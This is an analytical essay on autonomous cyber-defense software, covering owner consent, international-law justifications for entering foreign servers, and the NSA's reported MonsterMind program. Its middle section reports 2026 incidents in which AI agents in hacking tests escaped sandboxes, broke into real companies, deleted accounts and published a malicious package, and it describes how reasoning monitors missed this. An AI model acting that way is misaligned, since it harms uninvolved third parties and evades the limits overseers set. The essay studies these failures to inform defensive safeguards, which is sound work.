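In all four cases, territory is a poor test of which networks are a state's own. A territorial rule would prevent a government from protecting its own data abroad, yet allow its software into every hospital and home in the country. A machine's location does matter for deciding which other government might object.

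When a ministry uses a foreign cloud, ownership doesn't clearly show where its network ends, because the data and the hardware have different owners. The contract with the provider settles most of the question. The ministry may normally cancel logins to its own account, isolate its own virtual machines and restore its backups, so its software may do the same. Neither has permission to touch the provider's underlying systems or another customer's data, even if the attack comes from there.

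Estonia's data embassy is a simpler case. Estonia keeps copies of important state databases on its own servers in a data center in Luxembourg, and a 2017 agreement between the two countries gives the premises protection similar to an embassy's. Estonian software may defend those servers under every test except one based on territory. That permission does not extend to the rest of the building, and Estonia would need Luxembourg's agreement to use software that rerouted the data center's traffic.

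Hospitals are a harder case because help without consent can be useful to them. In April 2011 the FBI told a US hospital network about its Coreflood infection, and the staff found the malware on roughly 2,000 of 14,000 computers. The government's stop command had already halted the malware, so the staff could investigate instead of rushing to prevent further theft. But if government software had cut those 2,000 computers off the network, it might have disconnected some that nurses were using to monitor patients. The hospital knows which computers these are, so it could agree in advance to a stop command but refuse any isolation of its wards.

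Under a legal-control test, the legislature could remove the hospital's protection by passing a law that lets software enter any hospital in the country, because the hospital's computers would then count as the state's own. Legal control is more useful for deciding who may approve an action when the owner has not agreed.

In January 2024 the FBI cut off Russia's Unit 26165 from several hundred home and office routers that the unit was using for espionage. Criminals had infected the routers with malware called Moobot because they still had their default passwords, and the unit then used Moobot to install its own files. The Justice Department explained that, with a court's authorization, the FBI copied and deleted the malicious files and blocked remote access to the routers' settings, a change that owners could reverse. Russian officers had been running the routers, but the routers still belonged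 to the homes and offices. Under the consent test, a person would have to approve this operation, because the owners did not know about the infection and could hardly have agreed to its removal.

### What a rule based on consent would need

A test based on the owner's consent gives the most sensible answers. Software could act alone on the state's own systems and on any other system whose owner had agreed to that kind of action. A named person would have to approve everything else, at home or abroad. The rule would then cover the router in the flat, which Baldoni's wording leaves out.

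The rule would be easy to abuse, though. An internet provider could add a sentence to its contract that lets the government enter every customer's router, and millions of people would "agree" without noticing. The Coreflood operation used a better model, at least for the permanent step. Owners could refuse the temporary stop command, and nobody deleted anything until the owner had signed a form consenting to that deletion. Software that acts alone should need the owner's consent in advance even for a temporary step. The owner should be able to withdraw that consent, and a household should not have to give it to get an internet connection.

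It can also be hard to say whose consent counts. A hospital may lease a scanner whose manufacturer controls the software, and one customer on a shared server can't consent for the others. In such cases, defense software should act only on the part of the system that the consenting party controls. Even full consent from a company abroad may not satisfy that company's government.

Most owners of infected machines will never give written consent to have malware removed. The 19,000 computers from which the government uninstalled Coreflood were a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands infected in the United States, so a state that relied on consent alone would leave most of a botnet in place. But consent from some owners can help the state disable malware on other machines. When the FBI prepared to disable Snake, a Russian spying program, some owners gave agents physical access to their infected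 computers. With that access, the agents worked out how to control the malware remotely, and the FBI then asked for a warrant to disable it. An official who approves an operation after such tests knows much more about the likely damage than one who has only a list of addresses.

The software would need a list of every system it may touch and the actions each owner has accepted. If a system is missing from the list, the software should treat it as someone else's and call a person. Before acting on a listed system, the software should check a digital certificate that the owner has installed on the machine. An internet address is not enough to identify the system, because a provider may reassign it to another customer.

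## AI models that broke into real systems during tests in 2026

A list of permitted systems helps only if the software keeps to it, and an AI agent may not, because it chooses its own steps. In 2026, agents built by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into computers that nobody had meant them to access. Most of these agents were being tested for hacking ability, without the safeguards that normally ship with the models. The incidents are the best evidence so far on whether an agent can tell which systems it is allowed to access.

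### Four break-ins at Anthropic

Anthropic tests its Claude models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and find hidden information. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises behind all four incidents. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access but didn't say which systems were in scope. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two firms had left the internet connection open.

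In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and seven more attempts also failed. It then broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs because the company's name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user records and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. When an unreleased research model's target machine shut down on schedule, the model searched for it online and broke into unrelated systems nearby. It stopped when it recognized a real company's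 name.

The repository's security systems removed the package within about an hour. Anthropic did not learn what its models had done until late July, when OpenAI's disclosure of a similar case prompted it to search 141,006 old test runs. The earliest incidents it found dated from April, but the search missed the January case, which turned up in August. Of the three organizations in the July report, Anthropic could at first reach two, and neither had noticed anything.

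In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. By September, it had changed its mind and found that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned task.

The clearest sign of bias comes from Mythos 5, which could recognize real systems but mostly failed to do so in the middle of a task. When researchers showed each result from the run separately to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its written reasoning for only about 1 percent. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation.

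### What made the models stop

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. When researchers paused the run and asked, it identified the company as real 89 percent of the time, but 75 percent of the time it also claimed to have permission. It based this claim on the company's website being reachable from the exercise network and having the right name. When the researchers asked who had granted permission, it answered every time that nobody had.

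The researchers then replayed the moment of the attack with small changes to what the model saw.

| What the researchers added | How often Opus 4.7 still acted on the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

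More proof that the company was real made almost no difference, while a clear statement about permission did.

Such statements quickly lose their effect, however. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped at once in 90 percent of replays, but it stopped in only 40 percent when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. An agent working overnight would need the reminder before almost every step.

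The research model stopped partly by luck. In replays from the same point, it stopped only 5.5 percent of the time. But when the researchers gave it a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its target.

Newer models take severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, but still too often. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took such an action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave differently on the real internet.

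### When the network enforces the boundary

Anthropic's prompts contained a false statement about the network, whereas OpenAI had built an actual barrier. Its agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access, and could fetch software only through controlled services. Their task was to write working exploits for known flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used a previously unknown flaw in one of those services to get online on July 8. They then searched for the test's solutions at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and took over parts of its systems between July 11 and 13. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board that week.

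Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did and announced it on July 16. At that point it knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its own models were involved. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity inside the company's own network. On July 20, nine days after the first break-in, the two companies compared stolen credentials and found that they matched.

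OpenAI could have known much earlier. In May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On June 27, an alert led staff to discover that agents in a hacking test were using one of the services as a message board, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, they found that someone had taken control of that service. They traced the damage, took the service offline, and restarted the tests two days later.

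OpenAI's enforced boundary also failed, but the failure was easier to detect and repair. The agents had to do unusual things to get through the boundary, and these set off alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19. At Anthropic, the models used a connection that was already open, and no alarm went off. OpenAI could also repair the flaw once it knew about it, whereas nobody can quickly fix a model's tendency to misread its situation.

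In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the system prompt and surrounding software from its public products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test.

Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked a real system during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had gained access to three companies' systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, although in this case the testers had deliberately connected it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns against treating the OpenAI, Anthropic and British cases as one problem, because different controls failed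 in each.

### What a defensive agent would need

A ministry that lets an agent act freely on its own networks should list the permitted systems in the agent's instructions and also have the network block the agent from connecting to anything else. The equipment that enforces the block has to be equipment the agent can't administer. This is harder in defense than in a test, because a defensive agent's job includes blocking and rerouting traffic, and an agent that can change the firewall to keep hackers out can also change it to let itself through.

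The network limits and the agent's instructions depend on each other. Opus 4.7 took an open connection as a sign of permission, so a gap in the network limits can also make the instructions less effective. If the agent can reach the contractor's laptop, it may conclude that the laptop belongs to the ministry.

A second AI model that monitors the agent is useful, but it should judge the agent by the address the agent is about to contact rather than by the agent's reasons. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated too.

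A defensive agent that loses track of an intruder at the edge of the ministry's network should also be able to hand the case to a person without the handoff counting as a failure. The strict rule already requires a person at that point, and the replays with the research model suggest that an agent may well use the option.

Some of this evidence applies poorly to defensive agents. The prompts told the models to break into something, so a model that lost its target had a reason to look for another, which a defensive agent mostly lacks. The tests also had faults that encouraged models to stray. In OpenAI's test, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Straying was also rare. Anthropic's first search found six such runs among 141,006.

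But agents doing harmless work have also taken unauthorized actions. In May, an OpenAI agent filling in a spreadsheet couldn't open some linked files, so it tried to break through the network controls to get them. On June 18, another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Australia's public health insurance system while researching public spending on medicines, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). The agent accessed both public and non-public files.

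A defensive agent could also be misled, which nobody tried to do to Claude in these tests. Hackers who know that a notice about permission can stop an agent could put a false notice on a hospital's server saying that the server belongs to the ministry. Checking the owner's digital certificate guards against this, as long as the agent ignores whatever a system displays about itself.

### Who meant it?

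Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. AI agents call that assumption into question, and Sokhansanj thinks the US Congress may need to act. A federal appeals court has ruled that a person, not an AI agent, "accesses" a computer under the main US hacking law. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, thinks it is harder to determine which person does.

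Criminal cases would be difficult. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), some legal experts say prosecutors would face an extremely high burden without evidence that someone had designed the models to break into other networks. The legal news site Above the Law sees no sign of criminal recklessness in OpenAI's test, because the company clearly meant to contain its models, but it also rejects "It's OK if a robot does it" as an answer. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says Britain's 1990 hacking law may not cover someone who negligently or recklessly releases a system that can cause such harm.

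Negligence is a better standard than intent for judging responsibility when a defensive agent strays. No official will have wanted a ministry's agent to stray, but one will have set its limits, and investigators can ask what that official knew. One security executive compared such models to a tiger whose owner left the cage unlocked. OpenAI had some reason to check its containment after the alert of June 27. A ministry should therefore name the person who sets an agent's limits, as well as the person who approves each external response.

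Another government would care more about the purpose of the intrusion than about negligence. Suppose the agents had belonged to a rival's military and had broken into the government's foreign ministry instead of Hugging Face. The ministry would have found thousands of automated actions over a weekend, stolen credentials, copied files and traffic relayed through other people's accounts. That looks like espionage or preparation for an attack. If the rival then said that a test had gone wrong, the ministry could confirm that the agents were the rival's by comparing records, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did, but it would have more difficulty confirming that the break-in was unintended.

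The best evidence would be the agents' instructions and full transcripts, which a military would be unlikely to hand over. Even these might not be conclusive. Anthropic had the complete record of its own models' runs and still revised its explanation within weeks. It also regretted inferring what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

The agents' behavior could make it easier to believe the excuse that the software acted on its own. The agents at Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test, which a spy would be unlikely to steal. A defensive agent that strayed would look much more deliberate, because it would probably have followed a suspected attacker into the attacker's own network and disabled something there. A state that had ordered an operation would also blame the software, and a government that accepted the excuse once could expect to hear it again.

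Australia's reaction suggests that even a friendly government has little patience. OpenAI took about three months to disclose the June break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed "extreme concern", ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) reported, and called the late notification unacceptable, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026). A task force is investigating. OpenAI is from an allied country, and its agent had been looking up spending on medicines. If a rival's military had caused the break-in, it would need to call within hours, before the other side settled on its own explanation and perhaps began to retaliate. It could do that only if it noticed the break-in first. In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed before the agents' owner did.

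## A command server in an uninvolved country: what international law permits

A government that enters a computer abroad must justify doing so under international law, whether an official or a program made the decision. That is hardest to do when the computer's owner had no part in the attack.

In a hypothetical case, malware is encrypting patient records in the hospitals of state A. Its commands come from a university's server in state C that hackers have hijacked without the university noticing. A's intelligence service suspects that state B is behind the attack. A's defensive software could break into the server and shut down the program that sends the commands.

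A may block the server's traffic within its own borders. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper for the Australian Army's research centre, Haataja calls this a lawful exercise of a state's power over its own infrastructure, even when software does the blocking on its own. But if acting on the university's server breaches a duty A owes to C, A needs one of four justifications.

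| Justification | Must A show that a state is responsible? | What else A needs |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | No | Agreement from C's government, and a response that stays within it |
| Countermeasure | Yes | Usually notice, a proportionate response, and effects that A can reverse where possible |
| Necessity | No | A grave and imminent peril to an essential interest, no other way to avert it, and no serious harm to an essential interest of C |
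| Self-defense | Usually, though states disagree about attacks by private groups | An armed attack, and a response that is necessary and proportionate |

The conditions for countermeasures and necessity come from articles that the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, finished in 2001.

### Whether entry alone is a breach

Britain and France disagree on whether A would be acting unlawfully. Britain regards sovereignty as a principle behind other rules, not as a rule that can itself be broken. On this view, A acts unlawfully only if it uses force or tries to coerce C in matters that are C's to decide. Shutting down a hackers' program does neither, so A would need no justification. France's position, as Haataja reads it, suggests that any unauthorized penetration of its systems violates its sovereignty, even if it causes no damage.

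Most other governments that have published a view accept that sovereignty is a rule, but they disagree about how much harm it takes to violate it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but non-binding account of how international law applies to cyber operations, also treats sovereignty as a rule and records the same disagreement among its experts. New Zealand says that not every unauthorized intrusion is a violation. Visek (2025), in *International Law and Cyberspace*, recalls that the State Department's legal adviser Brian Egan took a similar position for the United States, saying that remote operations with little or no effect in another country were not automatically unlawful, but that government lawyers were still studying when such operations would be unlawful.

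Stopping one program on the university's server might stay below that line, but crashing the server might cross it if the server also runs the university's payroll. Intention doesn't matter for a breach of sovereignty, so A would be responsible even if it had meant only to stop the hackers and caused the crash by accident.

Software can't settle the dispute between Britain and France, but A's lawyers could tell it in advance to treat every entry into a foreign computer as a breach that needs a justification. The strict rule also draws its line at entry, so it is closer to the French view than to the British one. The British view would suit A tonight, but it would also let B's software into A's universities on the same terms.

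### Asking C, and what C owes

C's government can consent during the attack or in a treaty signed years earlier. The university's permission alone may not be enough, because C's sovereignty is at stake. If there is a treaty, consent is the easiest condition for software to check. The software has to determine whether C has signed the treaty and not withdrawn, and whether the treaty covers this malware and this action.

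Without a treaty, A has to ask C for help. Its software could send C the server's address and the evidence within seconds, and UN norms call on states to respond to such requests by helping. The message also has a legal effect. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript of the first full session of a new UN forum on cyber security, records South Africa's statement that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory must take reasonable steps against it. Lawyers call this duty due diligence. CCDCOE's *Applicability of international law*, a collection of national positions, quotes the African Union's 2024 view that states are obliged to combat malicious operations by private groups. New Zealand, among others, has doubted that such a binding duty exists for cyberspace.

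Even if C has such a duty, it hasn't breached it by failing to notice one hijacked server. The duty matters once C knows about the server, and what is reasonable then depends on what C can do. Kiribati told the UN session that the three people in its delegation were together responsible for the country's cybersecurity mandate, its incident response and its legal work on the subject. If C is a country like that, an unanswered message at 3 a.m. may mean only that the person responsible is asleep. Although software can measure how long C has been silent, a person who knows something about C has to judge what the silence means.

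### Countermeasures

In international law, a countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop its own unlawful act. A may not use a countermeasure to punish B, so it has to end the measure once B complies. Engineers use the word more broadly, for almost any protective step. *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2024) notes that the legal term gradually replaced "reprisals".

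Countermeasures are therefore a weak justification for entering the server. They excuse a breach of what A owes to B, but the server is in C, so even conclusive proof that B was responsible would not entitle A to enter the university's computer. A could instead respond to B without entering any computer, for example by suspending B's airline landing rights. The research project EU Cyber Direct reports the US position that countermeasures need not be digital. Japan, which passed a law in 2025 on entering attackers' servers, has likewise said that they need not use the same means as the attack.

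A's one way to reach the server is through countermeasures against C. A may take them if C ignores A's notice and due diligence is a binding duty, because C has then committed a breach of its own. The countermeasures would have to be proportionate to C's failure to act, which is a lesser wrong than the attack itself.

Before acting against B, A must show that B is legally responsible, meaning that the hackers are B's officials or act on B's instructions or under its direction or control. Software can match the malware to earlier attacks, but evidence linking a gang to a ministry usually comes from an informant or an intercepted call. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, adds that software trained on analyses of likely culprits may attribute attacks to Iran too readily and overlook other culprits. According to the International Law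 Commission's commentary, a state takes countermeasures at its own peril, so A would itself be breaking the law if it were wrong about B.

A should normally call on B to stop, announce what it plans to do and offer to negotiate. Software can send the announcement, but a person has to be ready to negotiate. The Commission's articles let a state skip the announcement when it must act urgently to protect its rights, and Margulies wants this exception to be broad in cyberspace. The exception removes the condition that slows a response most, in the cases where governments would most like to automate.

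Proportionality is harder still to automate, as two cases that Margulies discusses show. In the 1970s France stopped an American airline from switching to a smaller plane in London on the way from San Francisco to Paris, and the United States threatened to block all of Air France's flights from Paris to Los Angeles. In 1978 a tribunal found the threat not "clearly disproportionate" and remarked that judging proportionality "can at best be accomplished by approximation". In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that Czechoslovakia had acted disproportionately when it diverted the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project, because the diversion deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

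In both cases the judges compared how much the interests on each side mattered, and a program could not have found the answer by counting flights or cubic meters. A's software can count encrypted hospital computers, but it has no comparable number for a university's research or a government's wish to be asked first.

The effects should also be reversible where possible. Software can keep a copy of whatever it deletes, but it can't restore the time lost to an outage. Margulies points out that flooding a server with junk traffic seems reversible because the server recovers when the flood ends, but an investor who couldn't sell shares in the meantime has lost that money permanently.

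### Necessity

The plea of necessity fits the university's server best, because it doesn't require A to know who the hackers are or C to have done anything wrong. Patients' lives are clearly an essential interest, and an attack on many hospitals at once is a grave and imminent peril.

The difficult condition is that A must have no other way. A cannot plead necessity if the hospitals or their internet providers can block the server, or if the malware can go on encrypting without orders, because shutting down the server would then achieve nothing. A would have a stronger case if the server held the only copy of the keys that would unlock the hospitals' files and the hackers were about to wipe it. Copying the keys might then be the only way to save the records, and it would disturb the university less than disabling the server would.

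One alternative is to phone C's government, and testing every firewall rule can't show whether someone in C would have helped. Software may still be better than a tired official at working through the technical alternatives.

A also has to consider what else the server does. If it holds drug records for the university's teaching hospital, shutting it down could harm an interest of C that is as important as A's, and A's software can't detect that from outside. The plea is also unavailable if A contributed substantially to the danger, as it may have done if its government ignored years of warnings about hospital security.

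Courts seldom accept the plea. In the Danube case Hungary argued that ecological necessity had justified abandoning the dams, and it lost, partly because the danger was uncertain and Hungary could have dealt with it in other ways. Even a successful plea doesn't rule out compensation, so A might still have to pay the university for its losses.

### Self-defense

Self-defense permits the strongest response, but only to the most serious attacks. Most states decide whether a cyber operation qualifies as an armed attack by comparing its scale and effects with those of a conventional one. Germany calls this assessment "a political decision taken in the framework of international law". Britain's examples of operations that would qualify are interference with a nuclear reactor that causes widespread loss of life and an attack on air traffic control that brings down an airliner. Encrypting medical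 records would probably not qualify unless patients died as a result. Cuba told the United Nations session that a cyber operation is not an armed attack, because it lacks the physical characteristics of one.

Haataja invents a program called Chaos, modelled on the winner of DARPA's 2016 contest, to show what software would have to decide. Chaos traces attacks on its own government and disrupts the computers behind them. To act lawfully in self-defense, it would have to attribute the attack to a state in fact and in law, find that the damage amounted to an armed attack, establish that neither blocking nor diplomacy would be enough, and keep its response proportionate. Haataja thinks engineers could program some technical thresholds in advance, but not the political and strategic judgments. But if Chaos could meet all these conditions, and its government had authorized it to respond, its response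 could be lawful.

Anticipatory self-defense would be a weaker justification. If Chaos found a foreign back door in a dam's controls during a crisis, it would have to guess whether the other state was about to use it. Force would also be unnecessary, because Chaos could delete the back door.

Margulies is more optimistic about deciding in advance. If B launches an all-out attack on A's power grid, A has no time to study whether its firewalls are holding. But it can test them beforehand, learn that they would fail, and set its software to respond on that basis. This argument is good for a target that A has studied for years, but much weaker for a university server that A discovered ten minutes ago. Using force there would also raise another question that states dispute, which is whether a state may defend itself on the territory of a country that is unwilling or unable to stop an attack.

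### Margulies's four duties

Margulies finds autonomous systems poorly suited to judging proportionality because they lack context. One medical program ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk because such patients in its data had done well. They had done well because doctors knew the danger and sent them straight to intensive care. A's software could make a similar mistake if it learned that servers with little traffic are safe to switch off, and then switched off a backup that a hospital uses only in emergencies.

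Adding human oversight helps less than one might hope. Margulies cites automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, and notes that the pilots in the Boeing 737 Max crashes apparently struggled to take back control from the software.

Margulies nevertheless opposes onerous restrictions on autonomous responses. They would reward whichever state broke the law first, and governments would reject them. Instead, a state that uses such software would have four duties, each only as far as feasible:

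- **Reconnaissance.** It maps an adversary's networks before any attack, by espionage if need be.
- **Coordination.** It uses several systems with different methods, so that one can catch another's errors.
- **Repair.** It helps to fix collateral damage, for instance by sending a patch to a third country.
- **Review.** It investigates mistakes independently and changes the software accordingly.

A state that did all this would get some leeway if its response was somewhat larger than the original wrong. Margulies acknowledges that much of this is a proposal for how the law should change, and that the duty to repair is the hardest to carry out and the furthest from existing law.

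Reconnaissance is the weakest of the four for the case of C. In Margulies's example, a state plants malware in a rival's government networks, where it monitors for an attack and responds automatically. Under the French view, this would be a breach long before any attack, and a rival that found the malware could easily take it for preparation for one. Reconnaissance also doesn't help with uninvolved countries, because A would have to map in advance every university network an attacker might use.

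Coordination works only if the systems don't share a blind spot, as Anthropic's monitors did with the model they were checking. Review has held up better since 2020. Margulies suggested changing an agent's inputs one at a time to find the cause of a mistake, and Anthropic later investigated Claude's break-ins in roughly the same way.

### Who answers for the software

Haataja treats autonomous cyber capabilities as tools of the people who use them, and autonomy as a form of control that people exercise before they switch the software on. The state that designs and activates the tool is responsible for its effects, including unintended ones. Only breaching the ban on coercive intervention requires intent, and the relevant intent is the state's.

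International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) notes that AI systems may produce outcomes that are hard to trace to a specific human. This is a serious problem for a government that wants to discipline someone, and a good reason to name an approver in advance. It matters less for C, which needs to show only that the software was A's. "The software acted on its own" would therefore be a poor legal defense for A, though saying so might help calm a crisis.

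Haataja's analysis implies that automatic counterattack is legally riskier than a planned offensive operation. Stuxnet's makers knew which machines they wanted to damage and could test the malware against them. Stuxnet spread to other countries but didn't deliver its payload there. A program that answers attacks has to identify its target, determine which law applies and estimate the likely damage while the attack is under way. Haataja recommends rigorous testing, limits on where such software can spread, and a timer after which it erases itself.

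### What governments say about autonomy

States have said very little about software that responds to attacks by itself. More than 100 have now published views on international law in cyberspace, alone or through a regional group, but none of the first forty speakers on the subject at the 2026 UN session mentioned such software. South Korea came closest when it said that the speed and anonymity of cyber operations make attribution and response harder. It had published its national position in July 2025, and it accepts countermeasures in cyberspace, according to a summary of its views in CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*.

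Haataja notes that UN talks on weapons have dealt with autonomy for years, while the cyber talks largely ignored it. One exception was a warning at a December 2019 meeting of the UN's cyber working group that increasingly autonomous operations would be less predictable and so create mistrust. Canada now wants the new forum to work through practical cases, including ransomware in hospitals. An automatic response by the victim would be an obvious addition.

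In the meantime, governments can't infer much from one another's silence. Brazil told the session that the absence of a formal protest doesn't amount to acquiescence. The same applies to the silence after the Emotet cleanup.

### Where a person has to decide

None of these rules requires a named person to approve each action. Lawfulness depends on whether the conditions were met, not on who or what checked them. An automatic response that met them would be lawful. Even careful approval by a minister would not make an action lawful if it was justified as a countermeasure against B and B turned out to be innocent. The *Tallinn Manual* comes closest to requiring approval when it advises states to make a "full assessment" before taking countermeasures, which includes mapping the target system and reviewing the intelligence, but this advice covers what A should find out, not who should approve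 the action.

In practice, though, several of these decisions need people. Only C's officials can consent for C. Officials in A have to decide whether C has done enough, whether the evidence against B is good enough to accuse it, whether the harm to the hospitals amounts to an armed attack, and whether saving them justifies the risk to the university. They could make some of these decisions in advance for an adversary they know well, but mostly not for a server in an uninvolved country, because the answers depend on what that server does and how C reacts that night.

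The strict rule requires more than the law does on paper, but for a server like the university's, it requires little more than A would need anyway. While the officials are deciding, A's software can keep blocking the server on A's own networks, preserve the evidence and send C everything it needs to shut the server down itself.

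## MonsterMind and the case for and against automatic retaliation

In August 2014, Wired magazine reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was developing software that would skip these decisions and strike back at foreign hackers automatically. The journalist James Bamford had interviewed Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked the agency's files in 2013. Snowden said the program, codenamed MonsterMind, would watch internet traffic for patterns that suggested a foreign attack, as older programs did, but would also retaliate without human involvement. The Moscow Times' *Snowden* (2014) reported that the program was what finally prompted him to leak.

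### What Snowden said and what nobody confirmed

MonsterMind may never have worked, or even existed. Snowden described it as "in the works", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, and the NSA declined to discuss it. SecurityWeek's *NSA Has New Cyberwarfare Tool, Snowden Documents Show* attributes the disclosure to a leaked document, while The Christian Science Monitor attributes it only to the interviews. Nobody outside the government has since established whether the NSA built the program or how it would have retaliated, which could have meant resetting a connection or wiping a computer. In a June 2014 filmed interview published by PBS, Bamford asked whether the United States might automate its retaliation, and Snowden declined to answer that part of the question.

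Other leaked files make the idea believable. Schneier's *NSA Using Cyberattack for Defense* describes "dynamic defense", in which intelligence about an attack alerts code that the NSA has already placed on computers around the world. That code can reset connections, redirect traffic or send malware toward the target. The NSA therefore seems to have had most of the tools it would need, but this doesn't show that it let software decide when to use them.

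Snowden's first objection was that attackers route their traffic through innocent countries and disguise where it comes from. Someone in China could make an attack look Russian, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". He told PBS that the supposed attack might also be a diagnostic message from a hospital, or that a lone hacker might be working from a government office. Sean Sullivan of the security company F-Secure warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA’s ‘MonsterMind’ Defense System Could Launch Cyber Counterattacks Against Hackers* that the program might hit hijacked computers belonging to Americans or their allies. Snowden did not mind software that only discards hostile traffic at the firewall, which puts his position close to the strict rule.

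The other objection was about privacy. To find attacks on a whole country, the NSA would have to intercept practically all private communications entering the country from abroad, without a warrant or any suspicion. Human approval would not resolve this objection, because the agency would need the same interception even if an official approved every strike or the software only blocked traffic. A government that watches only its own networks largely avoids the problem but sees fewer attacks.

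### Why a threat might need to be automatic

The best argument for such a program comes from nuclear strategy. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, points out that governments sometimes bluff, and that even sincere ones change their minds when they have to act. Few people doubt that a country will defend its own soil, but a threat to fight for someone else's is harder to believe. One solution is for a government to leave itself no real choice but to follow through. *Credible Commitments* gives the example of American troops in Europe during the Cold War. A Soviet invasion would have killed tens of thousands of them, and the United States would have had to respond even if it cared little for Europe.

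The response doesn't have to be certain, either. Schelling (1980) makes this point in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. A government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still make one more likely, for example by putting its forces on alert, and its rival may back down to escape the shared risk.

Governments that suffer cyberattacks often do nothing, because the evidence is incomplete, the lawyers disagree, and the minister is afraid of making things worse. Attackers count on this. According to the official account, which Yurcik and Doss repeat in their 2001 paper *Internet Attacks*, the United States considered a cyberattack against Serbia during the Kosovo war, but events had made it pointless by the time the Pentagon's lawyers approved it.

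An automatic response would remove doubt about whether a state will retaliate. A small penalty that is certain may well deter attackers better than a large one that is rarely imposed. The response would arrive while the attackers were still using the server they attacked from, and it would work even if they had started by cutting off ministers' phones. It could also be milder than what an angry cabinet would choose, because engineers would have set its size months earlier.

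The Soviet Union came closest to building such a system for nuclear war. Its planners feared that an American strike would kill the leadership before anyone could order a response. According to David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), they considered a fully automatic system but built a more limited one, Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985. The leadership could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the general staff, a few officers in a deep bunker gained the authority to launch. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

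Perimeter is a poor precedent for MonsterMind. People made both the first and last decisions, and a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else. The Soviet Union also kept the system secret, so it did little to deter the United States. Its main benefit was giving Soviet leaders more time to decide. They didn't have to launch on the first report of incoming missiles, because somebody could still retaliate after their deaths. A government can get some of the same reassurance in cyberspace from good backups and a list of deputies authorized to give orders when the minister is unreachable.

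### Would the threat work in cyberspace?

To deter anyone, an automatic threat has to be known and believed. The retaliation also has to hit whoever attacked and spare countries that did not. The American troops in Europe met these conditions fairly well. Moscow could see them and guess what their deaths would lead to, an invading army would have been easy to identify, and the Soviet Union could avoid war by not invading.

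MonsterMind failed the first condition because it was secret. Popular Science's *Edward Snowden Reveals NSA's MonsterMind Program* compares it to the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, although the stakes in cyberspace are far lower. The device fails as a deterrent partly because the Soviets haven't told the Americans about it. A government could fix this by announcing that such a program exists, without saying how it works.

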